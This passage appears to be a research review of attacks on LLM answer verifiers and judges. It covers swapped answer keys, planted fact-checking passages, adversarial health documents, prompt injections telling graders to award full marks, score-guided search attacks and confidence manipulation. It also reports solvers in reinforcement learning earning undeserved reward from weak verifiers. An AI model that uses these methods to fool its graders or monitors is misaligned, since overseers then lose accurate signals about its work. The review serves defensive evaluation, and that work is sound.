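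Judges accepted many more wrong answers when the false keys were plausible than when they were random. Random swaps can produce absurd keys. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, one false key was Bing Russell, and the judge's reasoning identified the key as wrong and gave Shere Khan as the correct answer. On the science questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 94.1% of the wrong answers that matched plausible false keys, compared with 30.3% for random ones. GPT-4o accepted 60.5%, compared with 14.0%. A judge's learned knowledge therefore gives less protection against plausible false keys, which an attacker is most likely to use, than against random ones.

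Telling GPT-4o to judge only by the key reduced the loss from random swaps on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

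Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is an untested remedy. Zhao and colleagues found that this sharply reduced how often two Qwen models accepted empty replies. A judge that sees only "126" and "There are 126 schools" has less to recall and can do little except compare them. However, it would also be less likely to notice that the reference answer is false.

### Which source should the verifier trust?

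Suppose a judge learned in training that an alliance has 32 member states, but a quiz's answer key gives 33. The judge reads the same text whether another country has joined since its training or someone has tampered with the key. If a country has joined, a judge that ignores the key marks up-to-date answers wrong. If someone has tampered with the key, ignoring it lets the judge mark 32 as correct.

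When a key is false, a verdict that agrees with it on either of the paired answers must disagree with the truth:

agreement with the truth = 100% − agreement with the false key

On the randomly swapped science questions, GPT-5 agreed with the false keys in 95.3% of its verdicts and with the truth in only 4.7%. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the false keys in 35.1% and with the truth in 64.9%. A single score cannot reward both following a false key and rejecting it, so GPT-5 is the best judge in the table if the key is meant to be final and the worst if someone has corrupted it.

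The tester has to state in advance which source the verifier should trust. If the answer key may contain recent or fictional facts, the verifier should follow the key, and rejecting an answer that matches it is an error. Defences that supply a false key to expose an attack also depend on the verifier following it. If the concern is a tampered key, the tester needs a separate record of the correct answers and should count accepting a wrong answer as a false acceptance, even when that answer matches the key.

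A system can avoid part of this choice by having the verifier report conflicts with the key and letting a person decide whether the key is right. The tester would then measure how often the verifier flags false keys and how often it wrongly flags true ones. Lee and colleagues scored only verdicts of correct and incorrect, so their results don't show how well the judges could flag conflicts.

### Planted documents in fact-checking

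Many fact-checking systems search a collection of documents and give the most relevant passages to a language model, which decides whether they support or refute a claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted false passages in such collections. The attacker could add up to five short passages per claim but had no access to the search system or the language model.

A language model wrote each passage in the style of a news report or an official correction. The attacker tested each passage on a stand-in verifier alongside honest evidence, and revised the passage if the verdict didn't change. For the claim that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, one planted passage reported that a newly identified waterway connected Alabama to the Atlantic.

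The researchers tested 11 verifiers on 100 claims from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge (FEVER), health, science and climate. An attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict that the system gave with clean evidence, from supported to refuted or the other way round. A change to "not enough information" didn't count. The table shows the success rates for three verifiers on FEVER, depending on how many passages the search returned. (The results for ten passages label the first model Llama 3 8B.)

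| Planted passages | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 returned | Llama, 10 returned | GPT-4o, 5 returned | GPT-4o, 10 returned | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 returned | Gemini, 10 returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 59% | 43% | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% | 54% | 53% | 36% | 42% |
| 3 | 72% | 73% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 48% |
| 4 | 76% | 78% | 63% | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| 5 | 92% | 77% | 81% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

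When the search returned five passages, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 54% of the time with one planted passage and 92% with five. The fifth planted passage increased success because the search found nearly all the planted passages, leaving the verifier with almost no honest evidence. When the search returned ten passages, about five honest ones remained, and the fifth planted passage made little difference. Each figure is based on 100 claims, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

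Wu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 86% with less than one planted passage per million, or five in FEVER's collection of 5.4 million. When the search returns only five passages, the planted ones are nearly everything the verifier reads. With five planted and ten returned, the verifier also had honest evidence, but the average success rate was still high, at 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for the other commercial models.

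As with swapped keys, models were harder to mislead about facts they knew well. When the verifier judged a FEVER claim correctly both without documents and with clean ones, a false passage still overturned its verdict 52% of the time. The attack succeeded on 75% of claims when those two verdicts conflicted, and on 98% when the verifier couldn't reach a verdict either way, though those claims had no original verdict to reverse.

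In some reversals, the model wasn't clearly persuaded. In the Florida example, the reasoning model o1-mini explained that only Florida borders both bodies of water and that the evidence didn't support the passage about Alabama. It then gave the verdict "refuted". A reader who saw only the verdict would miss that the model had reached the right conclusion in its explanation.

Wu and colleagues also tried several defences. A classifier trained to detect fake news labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. Having the verifier judge every passage separately and take a majority vote often made the attack more successful, perhaps because each planted passage then counted as a vote. Grouping the passages by what they claimed and choosing the most credible group worked better but didn't stop the attack. Agents that ran their own repeated searches were misled in up to 94% of cases as the number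 of planted passages grew.

### False health documents and one honest one

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a University of Waterloo master's thesis from July, examines how far models adopt the position of the documents they receive. In the first of its two studies, six models answered health questions, such as whether a drug can treat eczema, after being given different documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures from an experiment with the same design. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the medical evidence when given a single document and a neutrally worded question.

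| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful, written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The model that wrote the documents in the last row received only the question and the wrong conclusion to argue for. Its documents reduced agreement with the truth to near zero on general health questions, even though GPT-5 had answered most of those questions correctly without help. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more heavily against misinformation about COVID-19. The models' training data may also have included more accurate material about it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

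The experiment used only 27 general questions and 22 about COVID-19. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the responses as independent even though each question had several documents. The fall is still large enough to leave little doubt about the direction of the effect.

The models also did better when some of the evidence was genuine. Amirshahi reports that one helpful document among otherwise adversarial ones substantially improved agreement with the truth. Wu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On science claims with five retrieved passages, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 95% of the time when all five were planted, but only 56% when one was genuine. Genuine evidence didn't fully protect the verifier, however, as a single planted passage among genuine ones still reversed 44% of GPT-4o's verdicts on the same claims.

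The thesis's second study tested five models on claims about COVID-19 research and on rumours reported in the news. The models often reversed their verdicts when given evidence for the opposite position. Whether that is a failure depends on the task, as it does with a swapped key. A verifier should reverse its verdict if its task is only to decide whether the document supports the claim, but if it has to decide whether the claim is true, it should also consider whether the document is credible.

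The second study also found that verdicts depended on the order of conflicting documents. In the earlier health experiment, order made almost no difference to GPT-4.1. Since the tasks and models differed, a tester can't assume order is harmless and should present each pair in both orders.

### Altering the claim and keeping the evidence

When the tester changes the claim but leaves true evidence in place, it matters much less whether the verifier trusts the evidence. The evidence and the truth support the same verdict, so a verifier that follows either should be right.

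Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, changed the spelling or wording of about 10,000 FEVER claims in 16 ways intended to preserve their meaning. They tested three older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Gemma 7B, given no examples in the prompt, was right on 77.4% of the original claims. Its accuracy was 75.7% when the claims used contractions such as "didn't", 70.4% when letters were swapped, and 50.9% when numbers or symbols replaced many letters.

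The paper gives an attack success rate of 34% for the last change. This is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, (77.4 − 50.9) / 77.4. The share of altered claims that received a wrong verdict was higher, at about 49%.

Some changes also affected the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, swapping characters changed an album's release year from 1997 to 1979. Two models changed their verdict from supported to refuted, and the paper counts them as misled, although the altered claim is false. A program that compares the numbers before and after each change would have caught this.

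In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) deliberately changed the meaning of claims by adding details, negations and hedges (words that express doubt). Only some of these changes reversed the correct verdict. Their hand-checked test has 200 claims built from 20 originals. GPT-4o was right on 90% of the hedged claims whose verdict should have stayed the same, but on only 50% of those whose verdict should have changed. GPT-4o may have recognised the original statement and given too little weight to the words around it.

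With 20 claims of each kind, those figures represent 18 and 10 correct verdicts. Some of the reversed labels are also debatable. One altered claim states that the public doubts a screenwriter was born in 1864. Evidence about whether the date is right can't show whether the public doubts it.

Automatic labelling was less reliable for claims whose verdict should have changed. People agreed with the automatic label for only 13 of these 33 claims, compared with 23 of the 24 whose verdict should have stayed the same. The researchers therefore checked the 200 test claims by hand. On that test, GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.4% across the kinds of alteration after training on ordinary claims, and 85.0% after training that also included altered ones. The gain is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of alteration, because the extra training used the same kinds as the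 test.

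## Instructions hidden in the answer and attacks found by search

A wrong answer can also include an instruction to the verifier. For example, below the claim that the baker has 96 rolls left, an attacker can add a line telling the verifier to mark the answer correct. Unlike a teacher's endorsement, this line gives no reason to believe that 96 is right, so it works only if the verifier obeys it, which makes it a prompt injection.

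The verifier can make this mistake because its grading instructions arrive in the same sequence of text as the candidate answer. The operator can put markers around the answer and explain that everything between them is material to grade, but the markers and the explanation are also text, and the model follows them only because of its training.

Even a crude command can have a large effect on an unprotected grader. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), inserting a command to give full marks raised exam essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by as much as 16 points. The grading prompt had no defence against such commands, and the grader was scoring essays rather than judging whether answers were correct.

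### How a search uses the verifier's replies

An attacker who writes a single command has to guess what will work. A search program tries many versions of the added text, keeps the most promising ones and varies them again. How much it improves the text depends on the feedback it gets from each attempt.

| Feedback | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Whether the attempt succeeded, but not how close a failure came |
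| Score or probability | Whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before |
| The model's internal calculations | Which changes to the text are likely to help |

Suppose the verifier gives 96 a 3% chance of being correct, and one version of the text raises this to 5%. The verdict is still a rejection, but the program knows that the change helped. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues express a yes-or-no verdict as a single number:

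F = model's score for "no" − model's score for "yes"

The verifier accepts an answer when F falls below zero, so any text that lowers F brings an attack closer to success. When the researchers could only add the strings they had found to the end of an answer, the strings fooled Omni-Judge 58.1% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 27.5% of the time, and Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

Testing the same text before and after a search shows how much the search contributes. *FlipJev* (2026) does this for models that make decisions such as sorting texts into categories. On 10 of 12 datasets, the starting text changed none of the decisions the model had made correctly and confidently, and on the other two it changed 3% and 7%. After a search of up to 2,000 attempts per item, the rates were 5% to 65%. Most datasets had only 20 test items, so a rate of 5% on those datasets represents one success.

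A search can also find one text that raises the grade of any answer it is added to. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a model wrote one text to add to every student answer in a batch, saw the resulting grades and revised the text. The model was not allowed to answer the questions, so any improvement had to come from manipulating the grader.

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) compares two targets for a search. Two small models each chose the better of two answers, and the researchers added text to one answer to make the model switch to it.

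| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B switched | Falcon3-3B switched |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Text from a successful search, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| A fixed command | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Search for a favourable explanation and choice | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Search for a favourable choice alone | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Random text had almost no effect, so the extra length can't explain the results. The search that also optimized for praise in the model's explanation was only half as effective, probably because it had to optimize for several goals at once. Both searches used the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models can't see.

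### RobustJudge's attacks and rules

The 2026 revision of *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compares many more attacks. Its testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attack methods, 13 models and eight kinds of task. Eight of the attacks are fixed edits, such as inserting a command, faking the end of the grading task or submitting nothing. The other seven use a search to find the attack.

The attacker can rewrite their own answer in any way, including by adding commands. They can't change the judge's prompt or parameters, intercept text on its way to the judge, or see competing answers. Attackers who use a search may also know the judge's prompt and scoring rules. The paper isn't fully consistent about whether attackers can see competing answers, because its formal definition of an attack includes the reference answer as an input, and in the paired tests the reference is the competing answer.

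For each item, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and the researchers checked that it was poor. A judge then either scored this answer from 1 to 10 or saw it paired with the reference answer, in both orders, and chose between them. In the paired test, an attack succeeds whenever the judge does not choose the reference. The table gives averages for three attacks and four judges.

| Task | Attack success in paired tests |
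|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics and knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% |
| Translating text | 35.3% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
| Summarising text or code, and writing code | 61.7% to 74.0% |

The first row is the most relevant to verification because its questions have right answers. In mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

These rates include pairs that the judge would have got wrong without an attack. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a rate of 50%, since the researchers present each pair in both orders. Mistral-7B's 60.0% may reflect poor judgment as much as successful attacks, and only a test on the untampered pairs could distinguish them. The same problem affects the comparison between tasks. The researchers suggest that clear standards of correctness leave less room for manipulation, but judges may also find it harder to recognise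 the better of two summaries even without an attack.

RobustJudge compared all 15 attacks on translation. A fixed combination of several injection techniques was the most effective against all four judges, ahead of every search. This seems to conflict with Maloyan and colleagues' results, but they ran their search on the same model they attacked. Several of RobustJudge's searches ran on a different model, and the text they found transferred poorly. RobustJudge also limited the number of search steps, so a longer search might have done better.

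### Raised scores and changed decisions

When a judge scores a single answer, RobustJudge calculates a gain that subtracts any change in the answer's quality, as measured by a separate automatic check:

gain = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before)

Any gain above zero counts as a successful attack. If a poor answer's score rises from 2 to 3 out of 10 and its quality stays the same, the gain is 0.1 and the attack succeeds, although a score of 3 would hardly pass. An attack can also succeed without changing the score. For example, inserting a command into a translation may make it less similar to the reference, which lowers its measured quality. If quality falls by 0.05, the gain is 0.05.

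This definition helps explain why the combined attack succeeded 94.55% of the time when judges scored one translation, but only 51.06% of the time when they chose between two. Seven attacks on single answers succeeded against GPT-5 82.82% of the time on average, but the average gain was only 0.12, or about 1.2 points out of 10 if quality didn't change. The paper describes these attacks as frequently altering GPT-5's decisions, but the test measured scores without a pass mark. The paired results are closer to verification because an attack succeeds only if the judge prefers the wrong answer.

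### The effect of the judge's prompt

The researchers also compared three widely used judging prompts and one of their own. The table shows how often judges failed to choose the reference translation when the attacker's answer contained a fake end to the task.

| Judge | Vanilla prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Researchers' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
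| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

The Arena-Hard prompt gave the best result for Llama and by far the worst for Mistral, so a tester can't assume that a prompt will protect one model because it protects another. The researchers made their own prompt by changing one component of the Arena-Hard prompt at a time and keeping the changes that helped OpenChat resist this attack on Chinese-to-English translations. The new prompt reduced the rates for Qwen and Mistral, but on the other languages OpenChat did worse with it than with any of the three existing prompts, although the researchers write that it consistently outperforms them. The study tested prompts only on translation, so a different prompt may be best for checking mathematics.

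### A test on a deployed judge

The researchers also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud, without knowing its model, prompt or defences. Fixed attacks barely changed the scores of one flawed answer, and a search guided by the scores didn't raise them reliably either. They then added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the answer produced by the search. The standard service's overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the text grew longer, and reached about 8 at 2,000 characters. The Plus version's score dropped to about 1 at some lengths before also reaching about 8.

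The answer still had its flaws, so a score of 8 was wrong. But this was a single answer, and its scores varied unpredictably. The result is better evidence that the service's scores were unstable than that an attacker could raise them at will.

### Commands in the answer and in the verifier's instructions

An attacker who can edit the verifier's instructions doesn't need to hide instructions in the answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) compared both kinds of attack using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three open models. All five models are now old. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the preferred answer.

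| Attack | Through the answer | Through the instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.4 points |
| Command after distracting words | 35.7% | 47.2% | 11.5 points |
| Command hidden in relevant text | 48.6% | 62.4% | 13.8 points |
| Text found by search | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 points |

Every attack worked better when delivered through the instructions. The paper's averages by model and by task should agree but differ by one or two points, which is too little to explain the gap between the attack routes. Attacks through the instructions still may not be the greater danger in practice, because few people can edit the instructions.

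As with RobustJudge, many successful attacks changed only the score. The search succeeded against Gemma 3 4B in 73.8% of cases but changed its verdict in only 35.6%. For GPT-4, the figures were 45.7% and 26.3%. Code review, the task closest to checking correctness, was the hardest to attack, and the search succeeded there in 51.8% of cases.

Maloyan and Namiot write that the search was the most effective attack on every model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents the same results, notes an exception for Llama 3.2 3B, on which the plain command succeeded 60.1% of the time and the search 58.2%.

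A plain command succeeded far more often in Maloyan and Namiot's study than the fixed command did in Maloyan and colleagues' study, where it changed about 5% of choices. The studies used different models and commands, and they also defined success differently. Maloyan and colleagues counted only cases where the model switched to the attacker's answer, while Maloyan and Namiot counted any score change of at least two points.

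A search can also find edits to the judge's grading criteria that weaken its judgment without inserting any command. Al Masoud and colleagues describe edits found this way that reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness in the areas the attacker had chosen. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria higher than the originals, so a person reviewing them would probably not have noticed the attack.

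### Attacks on stated confidence

Some systems ask a model how sure it is and pass low-confidence answers to a person. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower models' stated confidence by altering the question, the system prompt or the worked example. The models were answering questions, not verifying answers, and most of the results come from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

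One attack replaced, moved or deleted words in the question and used the stated confidence as feedback. Confidence fell on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points. The average drop across all questions was 7.6 points. The models also changed 42.0% of their right answers and 74.0% of their wrong ones. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because deleting a word can change what a question means. GPT-4o was more stable, with its confidence falling by 4.8 points and 13.3% of its right answers changing.

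Another attack searched for a list of words to add to the system prompt. The researchers compared it with randomly chosen words about confidence:

| Model | Confidence drop, random words | Confidence drop, search | Right answers changed, random words | Right answers changed, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 points | 10.3 points | 45.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 5.9% | 6.9% |

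The search clearly helped lower Llama's confidence, by as much as 29.5 points in one setting, but it changed only slightly more answers than random words did.

Confidence that drops only slightly isn't necessarily trustworthy. When the researchers deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value. If confidence hardly changes when most of the question is missing, it is probably a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. The attacks also only lowered confidence, which could get good answers rejected, but someone who wants the answer 96 accepted would need to raise it.

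### When a second model judges the answer

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence of four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Small changes to an image's pixels lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, without changing the answers themselves.

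The researchers used seven methods to estimate the model's confidence from its output probabilities and internal activity. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the attack, the median score across the methods was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower for every model and benchmark, so the models were almost always more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

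That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker who doesn't know this can use the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. In tests of two of the methods, this brought the values down to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than guessing.

A system that accepts only confident answers can then do more harm than good. The researchers set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

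They then gave a second model the image, question and answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct. The table shows how well the second model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over twelve pairs of models.

| Attacker's access to the second model | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|
| No attack on either model | 0.655 |
| None; attack aimed only at the first model | 0.571 |
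| Verdicts only | 0.601 |
| Scores | 0.480 |
| Internal calculations | 0.287 |

When the attack targeted only the first model, that model's own confidence signal fell to about 0.05. The second model still did better than guessing on the same images, but it was a weak judge to begin with and lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The second model did slightly worse than guessing when the attacker could see its scores, and it became unreliable in the same way as the first model when the attacker had access to its internal calculations.

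An attacker who saw only the verdicts had no clear advantage over one with no access, but could still reverse about half of the second model's verdicts. The verdicts that held were mostly those where the model's original score was far from the threshold between correct and incorrect.

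## Comparing model families and sizes

On the same test, larger models are usually harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family, and newer models often do better than older ones. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, because the verifiers are seldom given the same questions, attacks and prompt. Changing the prompt can even make larger models easier to fool than smaller ones.

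### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Zhao and colleagues gave their ten empty replies to all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (B). They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each model's verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The paper shows most of the false acceptance rates only as curves, so the table describes them in words.

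| Size | Empty replies accepted | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Fewest | 0.10 | 55.2% |
| 1.5B | Many more | 0.83 | 84.0% |
| 3B | Many more | 0.82 | 88.4% |
| 7B | 12.6% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| 14B | Few | 0.88 | 92.4% |
| 32B | More again | 0.88 | 93.3% |
| 72B | 66.8% | 0.88 | 94.3% |

The smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were little better than guesses. The 14B model did best overall, since it agreed with people as well as the two larger models did and accepted far fewer empty replies. The 7B model agreed with people no better than the 1.5B model did, but it rejected more empty replies.

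Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges on this evidence, but the advice may apply only to Qwen2.5. Llama 3 8B, which is in the recommended range, accepted 76.9% of the empty replies, nearly as many as the 70B version (80.6%).

Al Masoud and colleagues describe more capable models as less robust, but OpenAI's o1 was an exception in the same test. It was the most accurate model on VerifyBench and accepted only 6.0% of the empty replies.

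### Do large models solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that some models solve the question themselves belongs to a tentative explanation in which models of different sizes judge in different ways:

| Size | Suggested way of judging |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | Compares the wording and rejects obvious mismatches |
| 1.5B and 3B | Notices rough similarities in meaning but can't check details, so it accepts too much |
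| 7B and 14B | Compares the reply with the reference precisely and stays cautious |
| 32B and 72B | Solves the question and compares the reference with its own result, ignoring the reply |

Their evidence concerns the largest models. Removing the question, which left nothing to solve, cut the 72B model's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 11.6%. But the 7B model's rate fell by about the same proportion, from 12.6% to 1.9%. If only large models solved the question themselves, removing it should have made little difference to the 7B model. The 72B model also accepted 50.1% of empty replies to open-ended reasoning questions it couldn't see, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation.

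The standard prompt allowed only a yes or a no, so the models had no room to work through a competition problem. The 72B model still accepted "Solution" as an answer to 90.9% of AIME problems. It may have memorised the answers to some of these public problems, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

The hypothesis fits better when the models write out their reasoning first. The table gives their false acceptance rates in that condition.

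| Verifier | Grade-school problems | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

All four models accepted the most empty replies on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest. Model size mattered most on the hardest problems, where a larger model is more likely to find an answer that a smaller one can't. The models would produce this pattern if they compared the reference with their own solution.

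To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could have each model solve every question first, then check whether it accepts empty replies mainly on the questions it got right. They could also replace the reference with a wrong answer. A model that relies on its own solution should then reject the empty reply, because the reference no longer matches its result, while a merely lenient model should still accept it. Repeating both tests at all seven sizes would show whether the behaviour begins around 32B.

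### Why one model scored both 66.8% and 1.2%

Huang and colleagues found that size had almost the opposite effect. The table gives the average share of their 13 attack patterns that each model accepted.

| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7% | 22.8% | – | – | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.3% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | – |

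Larger models did better on average, but not against every pattern. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of unsupported claims of correctness, the highest rate of any Qwen2.5 size. The 72B model accepted 10.0% of imitation system messages, about twice the 7B model's rate. These messages made up nearly two-thirds of the 72B model's acceptances.

The mathematics-tuned models accepted about four times as many attacks as ordinary Qwen2.5 models at 1.5B, six times as many at 7B and ten times as many at 72B. Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy at the two smaller sizes, and found the tuned and ordinary models about equally good at judging real answers. A developer who chose a mathematics verifier by its accuracy would therefore miss this difference.

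Qwen2.5-72B appears in both studies, and its average false acceptance rate was 66.8% in one and 1.2% in the other. Several differences between the studies can't explain the gap:

- **The attacks.** Both studies submitted single punctuation marks. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model accepted a comma on 46% to 87% of problems, depending on the mathematics benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' test, it accepted 0.4% of symbols.
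- **The subject.** Huang and colleagues used only mathematics problems, but the model's average on Zhao and colleagues' three mathematics benchmarks was even higher than its overall rate, at 73.4%.
- **Written reasoning.** Huang and colleagues' general-purpose models reasoned before the verdict, while Zhao and colleagues' standard test asked for the verdict alone. Adding reasoning to the latter test changed the mathematics average only from 73.4% to 71.5%.

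Removing the question has a large enough effect, and the prompt that Huang and colleagues describe for untuned models omits the question. The table compares the two model sizes that Zhao and colleagues tested with and without the question, using averages over their three mathematics benchmarks.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, with the question | 12.9% | 73.4% |
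| Zhao and colleagues, without the question | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.7% | 1.2% |

When the prompt omits the question, Zhao and colleagues' rates come close to Huang and colleagues', and the larger model becomes the more robust of the two. The apparent conflict over model size may therefore come mostly from the prompt.

The explanation fails if the verifiers saw the original problem, and they may have. Huang and colleagues describe using a prompt without the question in their accuracy test, but don't say that they used it again for the attacks. They also write that they paired each attack with the original problem.

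The prompts also differed in two other ways that could then matter. They worded the instruction to reject bad replies differently, and Huang and colleagues' prompt labelled the reply an "extracted answer" rather than a "solution process", which may make a lone comma look more obviously wrong. Neither study tested these differences separately. Giving Zhao and colleagues' ten replies to the 72B model under Huang and colleagues' prompt, with and without the question, would settle the matter.

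### The effect of size in other tests

Lu and colleagues found that, on unmanipulated answers, larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers. The rate at which they accepted incorrect answers didn't fall as consistently and often rose, for instance when DeepSeek models judged answers from other DeepSeek models.

Some of that rise may come from stronger solvers making mistakes that are harder to spot. Judging other families' answers comes closest to a fixed test, because every verifier in a family sees the same solvers. On those answers, false acceptance fell slightly as the verifiers' solving ability rose.

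The table brings together the size comparisons within families. The studies measure different things, so only the directions are comparable.

| Study | Attack | Models | Sizes | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Empty replies, question shown | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | Uneven; false acceptance is high again at 32B and 72B |
| Zhao and colleagues | Empty replies, question shown | Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | Slightly less robust |
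| Zhao and colleagues | Empty replies in mathematics, question removed | Qwen2.5 | 7B, 72B | Slightly more robust |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 patterns | Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 72B | More robust on average |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 patterns | Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B to 72B | More robust, but still weak |
| *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* | Seven attacks on scores | JudgeLM | 7B, 13B | More robust on average |
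| Tiwari and colleagues | Text found by search | Skywork reward models | 1.5B, 7B | Much more robust, on very few problems |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Arguments against right answers | Qwen3.5 | 4B to 35B | Much more robust |
| Lu and colleagues | None | Four families | 0.5B to 72B | Mixed for false acceptance |

The clearest evidence that larger verifiers can perform worse comes from a single test, in which the verifier sees the question, the reference answer and an empty reply. The result still matters in practice because many developers use this setup to assign rewards in training.

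Solver size also matters, because a solver in training acts as the attacker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares 7B, 14B and 32B solvers trained on medical questions with the same weak verifier. The larger solvers gave better answers, but the undeserved share of newly awarded credit rose by about 25 percentage points for all three. In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, a 7B solver exploited its verifier less than a 0.5B solver did. A larger solver can earn more of its reward through correct answers when each problem has only one, but a long list of medical criteria may leave room for undeserved credit at any solver size.

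### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Huang and colleagues' results allow a comparison at equal size. The reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Qwen accepted about twice as many attacks as ordinary Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, but slightly fewer at 14B and 32B. The starting models probably explain the change in direction. DeepSeek built the two smaller versions from Qwen2.5-Math, which is easy to fool, and the two larger ones from ordinary Qwen2.5. Compared with the family it came from, each reasoning model accepted fewer attacks:

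| Size | Starting family | Attacks accepted, starting family | Attacks accepted, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 22.8% | 8.6% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 2.6% | 1.8% |

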